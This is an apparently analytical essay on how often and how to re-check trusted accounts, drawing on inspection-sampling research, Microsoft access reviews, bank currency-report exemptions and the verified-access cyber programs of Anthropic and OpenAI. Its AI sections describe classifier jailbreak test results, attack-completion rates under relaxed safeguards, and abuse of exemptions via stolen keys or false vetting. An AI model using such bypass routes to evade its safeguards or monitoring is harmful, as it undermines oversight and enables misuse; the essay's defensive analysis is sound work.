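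The loss from stolen data can't be measured as a daily rate. To prevent the theft of its support cases, Cloudflare would have needed a check that could block the export or detect the intruder during the four and a half days before it.

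## How often should trusted accounts be checked?

A higher alert threshold for suppliers requires few resources, but the checker still escalates only payments that look suspicious. An intruder who copies a supplier's usual amounts, times and destinations can stay below any threshold. Random reviews can catch this intruder because they don't depend on the risk score. A company can therefore set a minimum sampling rate, the share of an account's actions that reviewers examine at random no matter how trusted the account is.

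### A minimum rate for one supplier

The compromised supplier in the earlier example sends 120 payments a day, and 10% of them are bad. Suppose that the company reviews a random 0.5% of supplier payments and that reviewers recognise 90% of the bad ones they see. The chance that any one payment exposes the intruder is

0.005 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.00045

On average, reviewers will find the compromise after 1 ÷ 0.00045, or about 2,200 payments, which takes 18.5 days. Across all fifty suppliers, they have to review 30 payments a day. At $5 each, these reviews cost $150 a day, a quarter of the cost of the 120 false alerts that led the company to consider an exemption.

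| Share of supplier payments reviewed | Reviews a day, all suppliers | Average time to find the compromise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Reviewers never find it |
| 0.1% | 6 | 93 days |
| 0.5% | 30 | 18.5 days |
| 1% | 60 | 9.3 days |
| 2% | 120 | 4.6 days |

At these rates, detection time depends heavily on chance. With 0.5% sampling, reviewers find half of such compromises within 13 days, but one in ten goes undetected for more than 42 days.

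Normal flagging exposes a compromise much faster than random sampling if the bad payments look suspicious. The checker would raise about 11 correct alerts a day about this supplier, the first after just over two hours. Even at the higher threshold of 95, the first would come after about five hours. Random sampling is a poor replacement for risk scores, but it still works when the scores fail. If all the intruder's payments got ordinary risk scores, flagging would never expose the compromise, while sampling would still expose it in 18.5 days.

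Sampling also works badly against an intruder who sends a few large payments. If the intruder took $20,000 in one payment each day, reviewers sampling 0.5% of payments would need 222 days on average to catch the theft, and the supplier would probably notice first when it closed its books. The company can fix this by making a payment's chance of review proportional to its value. If supplier payments average $1,000, 30 reviews a day amount to one for every $200,000 sent. An intruder taking $20,000 a day would then be caught in about 11 days on average, whether the money left in one payment or in twelve.

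How high the rate should be depends on the cost of reviews and the risk of a compromise. Let n be the number of a supplier's payments that reviewers examine each day, and h the chance that someone takes over the account on any given day. With 10% of payments bad and a loss of $20,000 a day, the expected daily cost in dollars is

5n + 20,000h ÷ (0.09n)

The first part is the cost of reviews and the second is the expected loss from a compromise. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which happens when n is √(44,444h). If the chance of compromise is 1% a year, n is about 1.1 reviews a day, or 0.9% of the supplier's payments. If the chance is a hundred times lower, n falls only to a tenth of that. The formula doesn't depend on the number of payments, so a supplier that sends only 12 payments a day would need the same 1.1 reviews, or about 9% of its payments.

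### The square-root rule

Press (2009), in *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors*, found a similar square root in a different problem, the choice of people for extra security screening. Suppose that exactly one account in a group is the culprit. The chance that it is account i is pᵢ, and each review falls on account i with probability qᵢ. If account i is the culprit, reviewers need 1/qᵢ reviews on average to reach it. Averaged over all the possible culprits, the expected length of the search is

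p₁/q₁ + p₂/q₂ + … + pₙ/qₙ

The company can choose the q's, but they must add up to 1, so more reviews of one account mean fewer of another. Moving a tiny share of reviews to account i shortens the search by an amount proportional to pᵢ/qᵢ². Taking that share from account j lengthens it by an amount proportional to pⱼ/qⱼ². At the best division, no such move helps, so p/q² must be the same for every account, which makes each q proportional to the square root of p. An account that is 100 times less likely to be the culprit should get a tenth as many reviews.

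A different company might have 100 ordinary accounts and 900 trusted ones, with each trusted account 100 times less likely than an ordinary one to be the culprit.

| How the company divides its reviews | Share spent on trusted accounts | Average search if the culprit is ordinary | Average search if the culprit is trusted | Average over both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | 90% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
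| In proportion to risk | 8% | 109 | 10,900 | 1,000 |
| By the square root of risk | 47% | 190 | 1,900 | 331 |
| Ordinary accounts only | 0% | 100 | Never ends | Infinite |

Reviewing in proportion to risk finds a culprit no faster, on average, than ignoring risk altogether. Press attributes this to reviewers returning repeatedly to the same innocent high-risk people. They find an ordinary culprit quickly, but the rare search for a trusted one takes long enough to cancel out the time saved. If trusted accounts are fully exempt, the search has an 8% chance of never ending, so the average search time is infinite.

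#### What the rule assumes

Hoogstrate and Klaassen (2013) proved the rule in *Information Weighted Sampling for Detecting Rare Items in Finite Populations*. They assumed that there is exactly one culprit, that the inspector knows every p exactly, and that none of the probabilities change. They also assumed that the inspector draws at random each time, regardless of who has already been inspected.

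In the example above, an inspector who could work down a list from the riskiest to the safest, and who recognised the culprit at first sight, would need 92 reviews on average instead of 331. Customs officers could search containers lined up on a dock this way. The method suits accounts less well, because an account that passed a review on Monday may be under an intruder's control on Tuesday, so inspectors can't cross it off the list for good.

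Hoogstrate and Klaassen also consider reviewers who sometimes miss the culprit. If s is the chance of recognising the culprit in a review, q should be proportional to the square root of p/s. Suppose reviewers are only a quarter as likely to recognise misuse in a trusted account, perhaps because they expect to find nothing. The company should then review trusted accounts twice as often as the basic rule suggests. Busy accounts should have a lower chance of review at each appearance. Hoogstrate and Klaassen's example is frequent flyers, who pass through checkpoints so often that a low rate per trip still adds up.

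For a company with trusted accounts, the square-root rule's riskiest assumption is that the company has estimated each account's risk correctly. If the 900 trusted accounts were really as risky as the others, finding the culprit would take an average of 1,729 reviews at the square-root rates, compared with 1,000 at equal rates. The rule also assumes that the culprit did not choose an account because reviewers rarely check it.

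#### When there is only one chance

Meng (2012), a critic of Press, makes the best mathematical case for a full exemption in *Enhanced Security Checks at Airports*. He objects that someone carrying a bomb goes through the checkpoint only once, so screeners should minimise the chance that the bomber gets through rather than the average length of a long search. He also corrects a formula, from a later article by Press, that could give the riskiest passengers more than a 100% chance of being checked.

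Meng's example has 880 passengers and enough staff to check 220 of them. Forty passengers each have a 1% chance of being the attacker, 200 have a 0.25% chance, and 640 have a 1 in 6,400 chance. If screeners choose at random, the attacker escapes 75% of the time. The square-root rule lowers that to 33.75%, and checking only the 220 riskiest passengers lowers it to 15%.

The same argument applies to an account that can do all its damage in one action, such as copying a customer database. A company with few reviewers and accurate risk estimates would do best to spend all its reviews on the riskiest accounts. But it is hard to estimate accurately which accounts will be compromised, and the advantage shrinks if the culprit has to get through many rounds of checks, as an intruder who sends bad payments every day does. Meng shows that as the number of rounds grows, the best rates approach equal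 rates for everyone. In his example, equal rates let fewer attackers escape than the square-root rule once there are 15 or more rounds, because the square-root rule makes low-risk passengers less likely to be checked in each round.

### Fixed dates or random ones

Random sampling works for single payments, which reviewers can check in minutes. Companies also review whole accounts, which takes longer, so they may do it only every few months. They can choose fixed or random dates for these reviews.

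Suppose someone misuses an account for 30 days and leaves nothing for a later review to find. With a review every 90 days, the chance that one falls within the misuse is 30 in 90, or a third, provided that the misuse starts at a time unrelated to the schedule. Someone who knows the schedule can start just after one review and finish well before the next, and will never be caught. If the company instead reviews at random, with the same small chance every day and an average gap of 90 days, the chance of catching the misuse is

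1 − e^(−30/90) = 0.28

and the timing of the misuse makes no difference.

| | Every 90 days | At random, every 90 days on average |
|---|---|---|
| 30-day misuse, unrelated to the schedule | 33% caught | 28% caught |
| 30-day misuse, timed to avoid reviews | 0% caught | 28% caught |
| Continuing misuse, unrelated to the schedule | Found after 45 days on average | Found after 90 days on average |
| Continuing misuse, starting just after a review | Found after 90 days | Found after 90 days on average |
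| Longest possible exposure | 90 days | No limit |

Random review dates help only against someone who can predict a fixed review and stop in time. Against an intruder who continues until caught, fixed dates do at least as well on average and also cap how long the intrusion can last. With random dates, 37% of these intrusions would last more than 90 days.

Unannounced inspections can still be predictable. *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections* (Gandhi, Olenski and Shi, 2026) studied American nursing homes, where inspectors usually arrive without warning but on a fairly regular schedule. The homes reduced their efforts after an inspection and increased them as the next one approached. Patients' survival rates followed the same pattern.

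#### A model of when to use each

Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020), in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, worked out when a regulator should use each kind of timing. In their model, a firm's quality is either high or low and can change at any time. The firm can spend money on effort that makes high quality more likely, but the regulator can't observe that effort. The firm's income depends on its reputation, the public's estimate of the chance that its quality is high. An inspection reveals the true quality to everyone, at a cost to the regulator. Varas and colleagues looked for the inspection policy that serves the regulator best while giving the firm a reason to make full effort all the time.

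If the regulator uses inspections only to encourage effort, it should inspect at random, with the same chance at every moment. The firm will slacken whenever it expects the next inspection to be too far away for its current effort to affect the result. Inspecting more often than necessary at other times doesn't make up for this, so keeping the chance constant prevents slackening with the fewest inspections.

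If the regulator mainly wants information, for example to find a safety hazard, it should inspect at fixed intervals. Suppose an event that could change a firm's quality happens about once a year, and full effort keeps quality high 80% of the time in the long run. Immediately after an inspection finds high quality, the regulator is certain that quality is high. Its estimate of the probability that quality is still high falls to 96% after three months and 87% after a year, then levels off at 80%. An inspection two weeks after the last one would therefore reveal almost nothing new, and random timing sometimes puts inspections that close together.

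A regulator can combine periodic and random inspections by using two lists. Firms that have just had an inspection go on the first list and get a "holiday" of fixed length, during which nobody inspects them. When the holiday ends, the regulator inspects some of them and moves the rest to the second list. Firms on the second list face the same chance of inspection every day, however long they have been waiting. The policy is purely periodic if the regulator inspects every firm when its holiday ends, and purely random if there is no holiday.

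The payment company could use such lists for its suppliers, with fixed dates for a supplier whose finances may weaken through no fault of its own and random dates for one that might be tempted to pad its invoices. But the model does not cover account takeovers. An intruder has no stake in the supplier's reputation and could steal a password soon after a review. If the company pauses full reviews of its suppliers, it should keep sampling their payments.

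#### Breakthroughs and breakdowns

The best timing also depends on the kind of work. *Relational enforcement* (Achim and Knoepfle, 2024) summarises a result by Ball and Knoepfle (2023) that random inspections give better incentives when a worker must avoid a breakdown, and fixed ones when a worker must achieve a breakthrough. In Ball and Knoepfle's model, a project ends when there is a breakdown, a breakthrough or a failed inspection, and an inspection can reveal shirking from any earlier time.

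A bank employee who neglects risk controls may cause a collapse before a distant inspection arrives, so the threat of that inspection has little effect on someone already neglecting the job. Random dates help because the next inspection could always come tomorrow. An inventor who shirks, by contrast, delays the breakthrough, which makes the project more likely to still be running when a scheduled inspection arrives. Keeping an account secure means avoiding breakdowns, as in the bank example, so this result favours checking trusted accounts at random dates.

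Fixed and random inspection dates work equally well in this model if there are no breakthroughs or breakdowns and inspections always detect past shirking. Evidence of shirking never disappears, so a shirker gains nothing by finishing before the inspector comes. In the 30-day example, by contrast, the misuser escaped the fixed reviews only because the misuse left no trace. A company loses much less by using fixed dates if it keeps complete logs and its reviewers read back to the previous review, though it will still find the misuse too late to prevent it.

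The result changes again if inspections can miss past shirking. A second inspection soon after the first is likely to miss the same thing, so the inspector should leave a gap. If careful work greatly reduces breakdowns, the best policy is to follow that gap with random inspections, much like the two lists. If careful work has a smaller effect, inspections on fixed dates are better.

### An intruder who chooses the account

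A thief who knows how often the company reviews each account will look for the one it reviews least. In the example with 900 trusted accounts, finding the thief under the square-root rule would then take 1,900 reviews on average instead of 331. If the company reviewed all accounts equally often, it would take 1,000 on average, whichever account the thief used. No other way of dividing the reviews can guarantee a shorter average search, because at least one of the 1,000 accounts will always get a thousandth of the reviews or less. Meng also warns that terrorists may exploit any screening policy that treats people differently.

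Equal review rates are right only if the accounts are equally attractive to thieves. A thief can expect to steal the daily take multiplied by the number of days until discovery. To make every account equally unattractive, the company should review each one in proportion to how much a thief could take from it in a day. A supplier's account that could lose $20,000 a day would then need ten times as many reviews as an ordinary account that could lose $2,000. Under the square-root rule, the supplier's account would get fewer reviews than the ordinary one if it had the better record. The company could review an account less if it is especially hard to break into, but a good record is not evidence of that.

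Most companies probably face both kinds of intruder, since some thieves use whatever password they happen to find. A reasonable compromise is to start with the square-root rates and raise the rate for any account that a well-informed thief would prefer.

#### When the supplier decides whether to cheat

Economists use inspection games to study a contest between an inspector who wants to save money and someone who wants to cheat. Suppose a supplier can pad an invoice by $2,000. If nobody reviews the payment, the supplier keeps the money. If a reviewer catches the padding, the supplier loses business worth $198,000. Padding is profitable on average only if the chance of a review is below 1%, because at 1% the expected gain (0.99 × $2,000) equals the expected loss (0.01 × $198,000). A review costs the company $5 and saves it $2,000 if the invoice is padded, so reviews pay for themselves only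 if at least one invoice in 400 is padded.

If every supplier is honest, the company can save money by stopping its reviews, but then suppliers can gain by cheating. At least one side has a reason to change its behaviour unless the company reviews 1% of invoices and suppliers pad one in 400. A heavier penalty for cheating doesn't reduce the padding. If suppliers stood to lose twice as much, the company would need to review only about 0.5% of invoices, and suppliers would still pad one in 400.

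The company could stop all the padding by binding itself to review slightly more than 1% of invoices, whatever it finds. But those reviews would then find nothing, and a manager looking for savings would be tempted to cut them. Achim and Knoepfle cite a 1985 result by Reinganum and Wilde that an inspector can't achieve full compliance in a single encounter without making a binding commitment.

Achim and Knoepfle studied an ongoing relationship in which a firm reports its own breaches and a regulator occasionally checks. They found that a regulator who can't make a binding commitment can still get the firm to do its best and report honestly, but gains nothing from making inspections random. The firm notices at once if the regulator skips a scheduled inspection, but it can't tell whether the absence of a random one is due to neglect or chance, so the regulator can neglect its job without consequences.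 If the regulator could make a binding commitment, random inspections would be cheaper than scheduled ones.

Achim and Knoepfle open their paper with the Boeing 737 MAX. From the early 2000s, the US Federal Aviation Administration increasingly let manufacturers certify their own planes to cut costs, and by 2018 Boeing was certifying nearly all of its own work. Two 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people, and a congressional investigation largely blamed "grossly insufficient oversight" by the agency.

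Achim and Knoepfle suggest making a promise of random inspections believable by having one body plan the inspections and another carry them out, with public records of the sampling that anyone can verify. Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2018), an earlier version of the paper on random and periodic inspections, suggests more simply that an inspector who deals with many firms should inspect a fixed fraction of them in every period. The payment company could promise its suppliers 30 random reviews a day, let a program choose the payments, and have an auditor count the reviews, so that a missing one would be easy to notice.

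A company with too few reviewers may do better to concentrate them on some of its accounts. According to Varas and colleagues, Lazear (2006) concluded that monitoring should be predictable when it is very costly, and random otherwise. In the invoice example, reviewing 0.5% of every supplier's invoices would deter nobody, because each supplier would still gain about $1,000 on average from padding an invoice. If the company announced that it would review just over 1% of the invoices from half of its suppliers, it would deter that half with about the same number of reviews. This works on suppliers because they can cheat only through their own accounts, but an intruder would pick an account from the other half.

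### Trusted travellers

Airports face the same problem when they offer lighter screening to passengers who pass a background check. *Assessing the Security Benefits of a Trusted Traveler Program* (2012) notes that American airports then screened all passengers the same way. In an earlier version of the study, Jackson, Chan and LaTourrette (2011) of the RAND Corporation examined what would happen if attackers tried to join such a programme.

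RAND researchers concluded that screening trusted travellers less could still make flights safer. According to RAND's *Costs, Benefits, and Efficiency of Aviation Security Measures* (2012), this depends on high participation and on the airport using the resources it saves to screen everyone else better. ASIS's *RAND* (2011), a summary in the security trade press, adds that the conclusion was theoretical and held in most circumstances but not all. The researchers also made it conditional on their model of detection being reasonable.

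An example with invented figures shows why both conditions matter. Suppose an airport gives every passenger one unit of screening, which catches half of attackers, and each further unit would catch half of those who remain. Half of all passengers then join the programme and get half a unit each, which catches 29% of the attackers among them. The airport moves the screening it saves to the other passengers, who now get one and a half units each, which catches 65% of the attackers among them. The airport catches more attackers than before as long as fewer than 41% of attackers get into the programme.

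If only a tenth of passengers join, the airport has much less to spend on checking the rest, and the limit falls to about 8%. If the airport keeps the savings, even one attacker in the programme makes flights less safe than before. HSBC was closer to the last case, because it exempted most of its wire transfers while cutting the resources of the department that was supposed to monitor the rest.

Trusted passengers in this example still get some screening. If the airport stopped screening them and gave everyone else two units each, it would catch 75% of attackers outside the programme. The limit would fall from 41% to a third, and any attacker who got into the programme would be certain to board.

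## What should re-verification check, and who should do it?

Re-verification checks whether a supplier should keep its standing approval, whereas a random review checks only whether one payment was good. No single check is enough for re-verification, because a takeover, a dishonest principal, a manipulated agent and an outdated approval leave different signs. By splitting the check into five questions, the payment company can see which of these failures it has looked for.

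### Five questions about a trusted account

| Question | How to check it | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this still the same principal? | Company registers, contracts, staff records | A business with new owners, an employee who has left | A thief using the real principal's login |
| Does the principal control the credentials? | A physical login key, a call to a number already on file | Stolen or shared passwords and keys | A dishonest principal, an agent following planted instructions |
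| Is the need still there? | Contract dates, the manager who asked for the approval | Abandoned accounts | A thief in an account that the company still needs |
| Is the scope still right? | Comparing what the account may do with what its work requires | Permissions wider than the job | Misuse within the permitted limits |
| Has conduct been consistent with the grant? | Logs, alerts and random reviews since the last check | Any failure that changes what the account does | Misuse that looks normal or that nobody logged |

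A supplier that has started to pad its invoices will still pass the first four questions. It is the same company, it holds its own passwords, it has a contract, and it sends only permitted kinds of payment. Only its conduct can reveal the padding, so an organization that stops logging an exempted account loses its best means of re-verifying it.

Checking whether an account still needs all its access rarely exposes a thief, but it can limit the damage one could do. If the payment company finds that a supplier with a daily limit of $20,000 never needs more than $2,000, lowering the limit to $2,000 cuts the possible daily loss by 90%, whether or not a thief already has access to the account.

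Different people can answer different questions. The purchasing manager knows whether the company still needs the supplier, but also wants its payments to go through smoothly. The security team can test the login but may not know what the contract covers. Checking through the account itself is the least reliable option, because an intruder who controls the supplier's mailbox will reply that all is well.

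### Access reviews at Microsoft

Microsoft sells a service that lets companies set rules for signing in, such as requiring a second proof of identity or blocking certain countries. Some employees need exceptions. Microsoft's *Use access reviews to manage users excluded from Conditional Access policies* warns that the list of exceptions often starts short and grows, and that people can stay on it after they no longer qualify. Its example of a remedy concerns employees who travel to blocked countries:

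1. An administrator creates a group for the exceptions and applies the rule to everyone outside it.
2. Employees who are about to travel join the group. The company can let them add themselves.
3. Every week, the system asks each member to confirm that they still need access from a blocked country.
4. The system removes anyone who doesn't answer, and the rule then applies to that person again.
5. Administrators can look up who stayed, who was removed and what happened during the review.

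This works well when an employee comes home and forgets about the exception. But it checks only whether the access is still needed, and whoever controls the account gives the answer. A thief with an employee's password could add the account to the group and confirm every week that the access was still necessary.

Microsoft's other example has a more independent reviewer. It concerns employees allowed to use older sign-in methods that Microsoft advises companies to block. Business unit heads can decide who keeps this exception, and the system removes it from anyone they don't approve.

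However, an exception doesn't always end when its reviewers fail to respond. Bohn (2020), in *Azure AD Mailbag*, an article from Microsoft's identity team, explains that administrators can have the system approve unanswered cases instead of removing them. With that setting, an exception lasts as long as nobody reviews it. The system can also decide based on the account's last login or use. This helps clear out dormant accounts, but a thief's logins count as use, so a stolen account could keep its exception while an employee on long leave lost theirs. The system can't remove anyone from groups that a company manages on its own servers, so an administrator has to carry out those decisions by hand.

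### Exemptions from currency reports

American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to FinCEN, part of the Treasury. A supermarket that banks its takings every day would generate hundreds of reports a year that tell investigators almost nothing. A federal regulation, section 1020.315 of Title 31, lets banks exempt such customers. In the version that took effect in January 2009, the procedure for an ordinary business is as follows:

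1. The bank checks that the business qualifies. It must be an American business that often makes large cash transactions, and it must normally have had an account for at least two months. A business that earns more than half its revenue from certain activities, such as gambling, pawnbroking or selling vehicles, does not qualify.
2. The bank notifies FinCEN within 30 days of the first transaction that it wants to exempt.
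3. It stops filing currency reports on that customer.
4. At least once a year, it checks that the business still qualifies and that the bank's monitoring for suspicious activity covers the account.
5. If the business no longer qualifies, the bank starts filing reports again.

The bank must still report suspicious transactions by an exempted customer, so the exemption removes only the routine report triggered by the amount alone. This is closer to the higher alert threshold for suppliers than to a full exemption. The remaining duty to report protects the public only if the bank's monitoring works, and TD Bank did not monitor most of its transactions.

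Under the regulation, a bank that skips its annual review of an exempt customer breaks the rule, but unlike in Microsoft's travel example, the exemption does not end automatically. The bank reviews its own customers, so nobody else is waiting for the result. Before 2009, banks also had to renew the exemptions of ordinary businesses with FinCEN every two years. Dropping that requirement reduced paperwork, but it also removed a renewal whose absence FinCEN could have noticed. Now an examiner has to check the bank's files to discover that a review was missed.

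Some customers, including other banks and government bodies, need no annual review. That is reasonable for checking identity, since a city government rarely becomes a different kind of entity. But a stable identity doesn't rule out a dishonest official in the city treasurer's office, so detecting one depends on suspicious-activity monitoring.

### Anthropic's verified users

Some customers of AI companies do legitimate work that looks like an attack. A security tester and a thief may both ask a model to break into a system to see whether it can be done. The difference is who is asking and who gave permission.

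Anthropic granted such exemptions in 2025, when it added classifiers to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), customers with a legitimate business need could use models without the real-time blocking. Staff first examined each organisation's legitimacy, security practices and compliance with Anthropic's policies. The company's rules required it to show that other controls, such as monitoring and log retention, gave "equivalent levels of assurance".

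The report considers whether someone could abuse such an exemption by obtaining it under false pretences or by stealing an exempted customer's API key. Anthropic judged both unlikely because it monitored how these customers used the models, imposed security requirements on them, and paid outside firms to watch for leaked keys. There is less evidence for this judgment than for the classifiers. In a public test of an earlier version of the classifiers, 339 people got past them on one question, but only four got answers to all eight. The published report describes no similar test of the vetting or of the protections against stolen keys.

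#### The tiers of October 2026

On 6 October 2026, Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that the expanded program merged two earlier schemes. One, Project Glasswing, let organisations that secure critical software use the company's Claude Mythos models. The other reduced safeguards on other models for approved security teams. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers.

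| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main work allowed | Investigating incidents, analysing malware, confirming software flaws | Authorised break-in tests, writing attack tools | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Users | No default limit for organisations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
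| Who decides | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic, in collaboration with the US government |

Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports how much each access tier relaxes the safeguards. Anthropic tested its model Claude Opus 5.5 on ten simulated multi-stage attacks, running each five times. Without special access, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34.

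According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026), the model's success rate with no safeguards was 67.6%, nearly the same as the 68% under Red Team Access. On this test, a thief who stole a Defense login would gain a little, while one who stole a Red Team login would gain nearly everything the model could do. Anthropic asks more of Red Team members, and this difference is a good reason to do so.

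Every tier still prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, mass destruction of data, election interference and requests with a stated malicious purpose. Help Net Security reports that real-time blocks still stop Red Team members from deploying ransomware or testing high-risk safety systems. The program does not change Anthropic's safeguards in other fields, such as biology.

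#### Identity, credentials and scope

Anthropic establishes who the principal is by checking an individual's government identity document or an organisation's registration. For the Red Team tier, it prefers evidence it can verify itself, such as a certification directory, and says a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. An approval covers only one of a customer's Anthropic organisations. Work for the customer's own clients needs separate approval, which makes it harder for an approved company to let strangers use its access.

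The credential rules differ by tier. Defense members need multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) and must replace API keys at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, they need phishing-resistant authentication and can no longer use static or long-lived keys. Red Team members must already have phishing-resistant logins, devices controlled by the organisation, limits on outgoing network traffic and background checks. Specialized Access adds single sign-on and malware protection.

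If METR's stolen key had expired after seven days, the thief would have used about a third as many credits at the same rate, unless the thief could also steal the replacement. Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation* describes a stricter arrangement. A program proves its identity through a service the customer already runs and receives a token that expires within minutes, so there is no permanent key to steal. An intruder who controls the program could still request new tokens, so this protects the credential only as well as the customer protects its own machines.

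Customers vouch for many of these controls themselves, but Anthropic's console enforces some of them. A workspace stays inactive until it meets the requirements the console can check. If a Red Team or Specialized customer exceeds its user limit, all its workspaces lose access until it is back within the limit. Customers on the smaller Team plan can't limit Defense Access to selected users, so it also relaxes the safeguards for employees who do no security work.

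#### Who reads the flags?

To check conduct, Anthropic keeps data about how members use its models. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that misuse can be spread over many sessions and accounts, so checking each exchange separately and then discarding it isn't enough. Stolen credentials are also hard to detect without a record of normal use.

An earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) makes an exception to this rule by letting organisations already exempt from data retention for the company's most capable models use the program without retention too. Those customers have fewer blocks and less monitoring. The rules before October were stricter, and Anthropic told a customer whose data it did not retain to set up a separate workspace with retention turned on.

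By default, the program also requires that people can review automated safety flags. Amazon's Bedrock service, through which some customers use Claude, doesn't support this yet, so Anthropic at first admitted only Bedrock customers who were exempt from data retention. The exemption reflects a judgement about which organisations Anthropic trusts, but it is odd that a program that relies on monitoring admitted only the Bedrock customers Anthropic could monitor least.

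Anthropic plans to close the gap with a system called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Customers will keep the data in cloud storage they control, and Anthropic's software will look for signs of misuse or stolen credentials. Any flags will go to the customer's own staff, without an Anthropic employee having to read them.

The customer's staff are probably the best reviewers when a login may have been stolen, because they can ask a colleague whether she really ran a test at three in the morning. But if the customer itself is misusing the model, its staff are the worst reviewers, because the warning would go to the company it is about. Sending a small random share of flags to an outside reviewer would cover that case, with some loss of privacy.

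#### Renewal and withdrawal

Anthropic can narrow or withdraw a grant at any time if it sees activity that violates its policies. Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an approval email from September, limited the grant to the uses described in the application. A reviewer can therefore compare the account's activity with that written description.

Neither version of the program's rules gives an expiry date for grants of access. Existing members also moved into the new program without reapplying. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic would automatically evaluate members of the older verification program for access to the newer models, and that Glasswing members would enter the Specialized tier without reapproval for the models they already used. Anthropic had already vetted these organisations, and the transition spared them weeks of delay. But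 the new tier and more capable models were also a natural occasion to check whether each member still needed its existing access.

At first, Anthropic accepted no applications for customer-facing products built on the relaxed models. It now accepts them for defensive products if Anthropic retains the data and customers can neither direct the model nor see its raw output. It also now aims to decide Defense applications within two days.

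### OpenAI's verified users

OpenAI runs a similar programme called Trusted Access for Cyber, which it describes as the governance model for Daybreak, its set of security products. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026) reports that the company's ordinary models block most cybersecurity prompts, and that Daybreak removes many of those filters. In August 2026, it added two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. OpenAI's usage policies and other safeguards still apply, and members may work only on systems they own, operate or have explicit permission to test.

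OpenAI checks the person and their credentials separately. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, individuals first prove their identity through the company Persona, using a government document and other signals such as the condition of their device. From 1 September 2026, they must also log in with a passkey stored on a physical device, which, unlike a password, can't be stolen by tricking them into typing it. Members who don't comply return to standard access but can still use ChatGPT.

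That requirement built on rules from earlier in the year. OpenAI's *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026) describes a setting that replaces passwords with passkeys or security keys, shortens login sessions, sends alerts about new logins and turns off account recovery by email or text message. OpenAI required this setting from 1 June for individual members using the most permissive models. Organisations could instead attest that their own login system resisted phishing. Under the stricter recovery rules, OpenAI's support staff can't restore the account of a member who loses every key.

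For organisations, OpenAI requires an administrator to approve and submit the application. A single approval covers the API, ChatGPT and Codex. This saves a second application, but one mistaken approval relaxes the filters in all three.

### When trust lapses by mistake

In August 2026, some individual members of Daybreak Blue lost access. OpenAI said it had corrected a technical issue in its verification process and removed access from the affected accounts. It said "This was our error" and asked members who received an email about the problem to verify themselves again.

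Repeating the verification did not restore access for some members. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue, re-verification now says ineligible* (2026), a discussion on OpenAI's community forum, one member wrote that he had held approved access for more than a month but was found ineligible when he verified again. Support staff told him that they could neither restore the earlier result nor change the new one. Another member reported the same experience on 19 August.

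These reports come from the users themselves, and OpenAI has not explained the fault in detail. If the faulty process approved people who should have failed, OpenAI was right to remove them. If it affected people who qualified, OpenAI cut off legitimate researchers. Either way, members who believed the re-verification result was wrong had no one to appeal to.

The cost of withdrawing trust by default depends mainly on how an account is handled after it loses trust. Suppose a trusted supplier of the payment company fails to answer a re-verification request, and its exemption lapses for ten days. The checker will raise about 24 false alerts on its payments, which cost $120 at $5 each. If a thief is using the account and normal review ends the theft 30 days sooner, the company saves $600,000.

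| What happens for ten days | Cost if the supplier is honest | Share of silent accounts that must be compromised for the lapse to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Normal review | $120 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Normal review, with $20 of delay for each false alert | $600 | 1 in 1,000 |
| No payments at all, with $20 of delay for each payment | $24,000 | 1 in 25 |

Returning a silent account to normal review is a minor step, so the company should take it readily. Stopping its payments is much more serious and requires evidence that something is wrong. OpenAI's members who lost trusted access could still use ordinary ChatGPT, but for a researcher whose prompts the standard filters block, the loss is closer to the last row of the table.

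There is a case for letting a trusted account's exemption lapse by default, with protections for honest users. The company can warn the account before the deadline, keep a record of the earlier approval, and authorise someone to correct mistaken results. If a lapse would stop someone's work, a short extension with closer monitoring may be better than an immediate cut-off, unless there are signs that the account has been taken over.

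### Reviewers who renew everything

The main objection to re-verification is that reviewers will approve whatever they are given because, as with exemption lists, ending a grant brings complaints, while renewing a bad one usually brings none. Long lists make this worse, since a manager who receives 300 names once a year is unlikely to look closely at each one.

It is hard to say how often this happens. Microsoft's guide and Bohn's article explain how to set up access reviews, but give no approval rates and no test of whether reviewers notice a grant that should end. Even a high approval rate would be weak evidence of careless reviewing, because a careful reviewer can have one too. Suppose a company reviews 1,000 grants, of which 20 should end. A careful reviewer who finds 16 of them and makes no other mistakes will approve 98.4% of the grants, while one who approves everything without reading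 will approve 100%.

#### Planted cases

A company can tell the two reviewers apart by adding a few false grants to the list, such as one for a supplier whose contract has ended. Someone who normally catches 80% of bad grants has less than a 1% chance of missing three in a row (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008), so a reviewer who approves three false grants raises serious doubts.

The planted grants have to look real without giving anyone real access. They test only whether reviewers catch the kinds of failure the grants imitate. A reviewer who spots expired contracts may still approve a supplier whose email account is controlled by a thief. The company would need a different test for that, such as a staged request to change bank details.

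#### Expiry by default

If a grant ends unless somebody renews it, the user who wants it has to act, and the reviewer doesn't have to argue for removing it. Microsoft's travel example works this way. This should remove many abandoned accounts, but it doesn't stop a reviewer who clicks "approve" for every name or a thief who asks for renewal.

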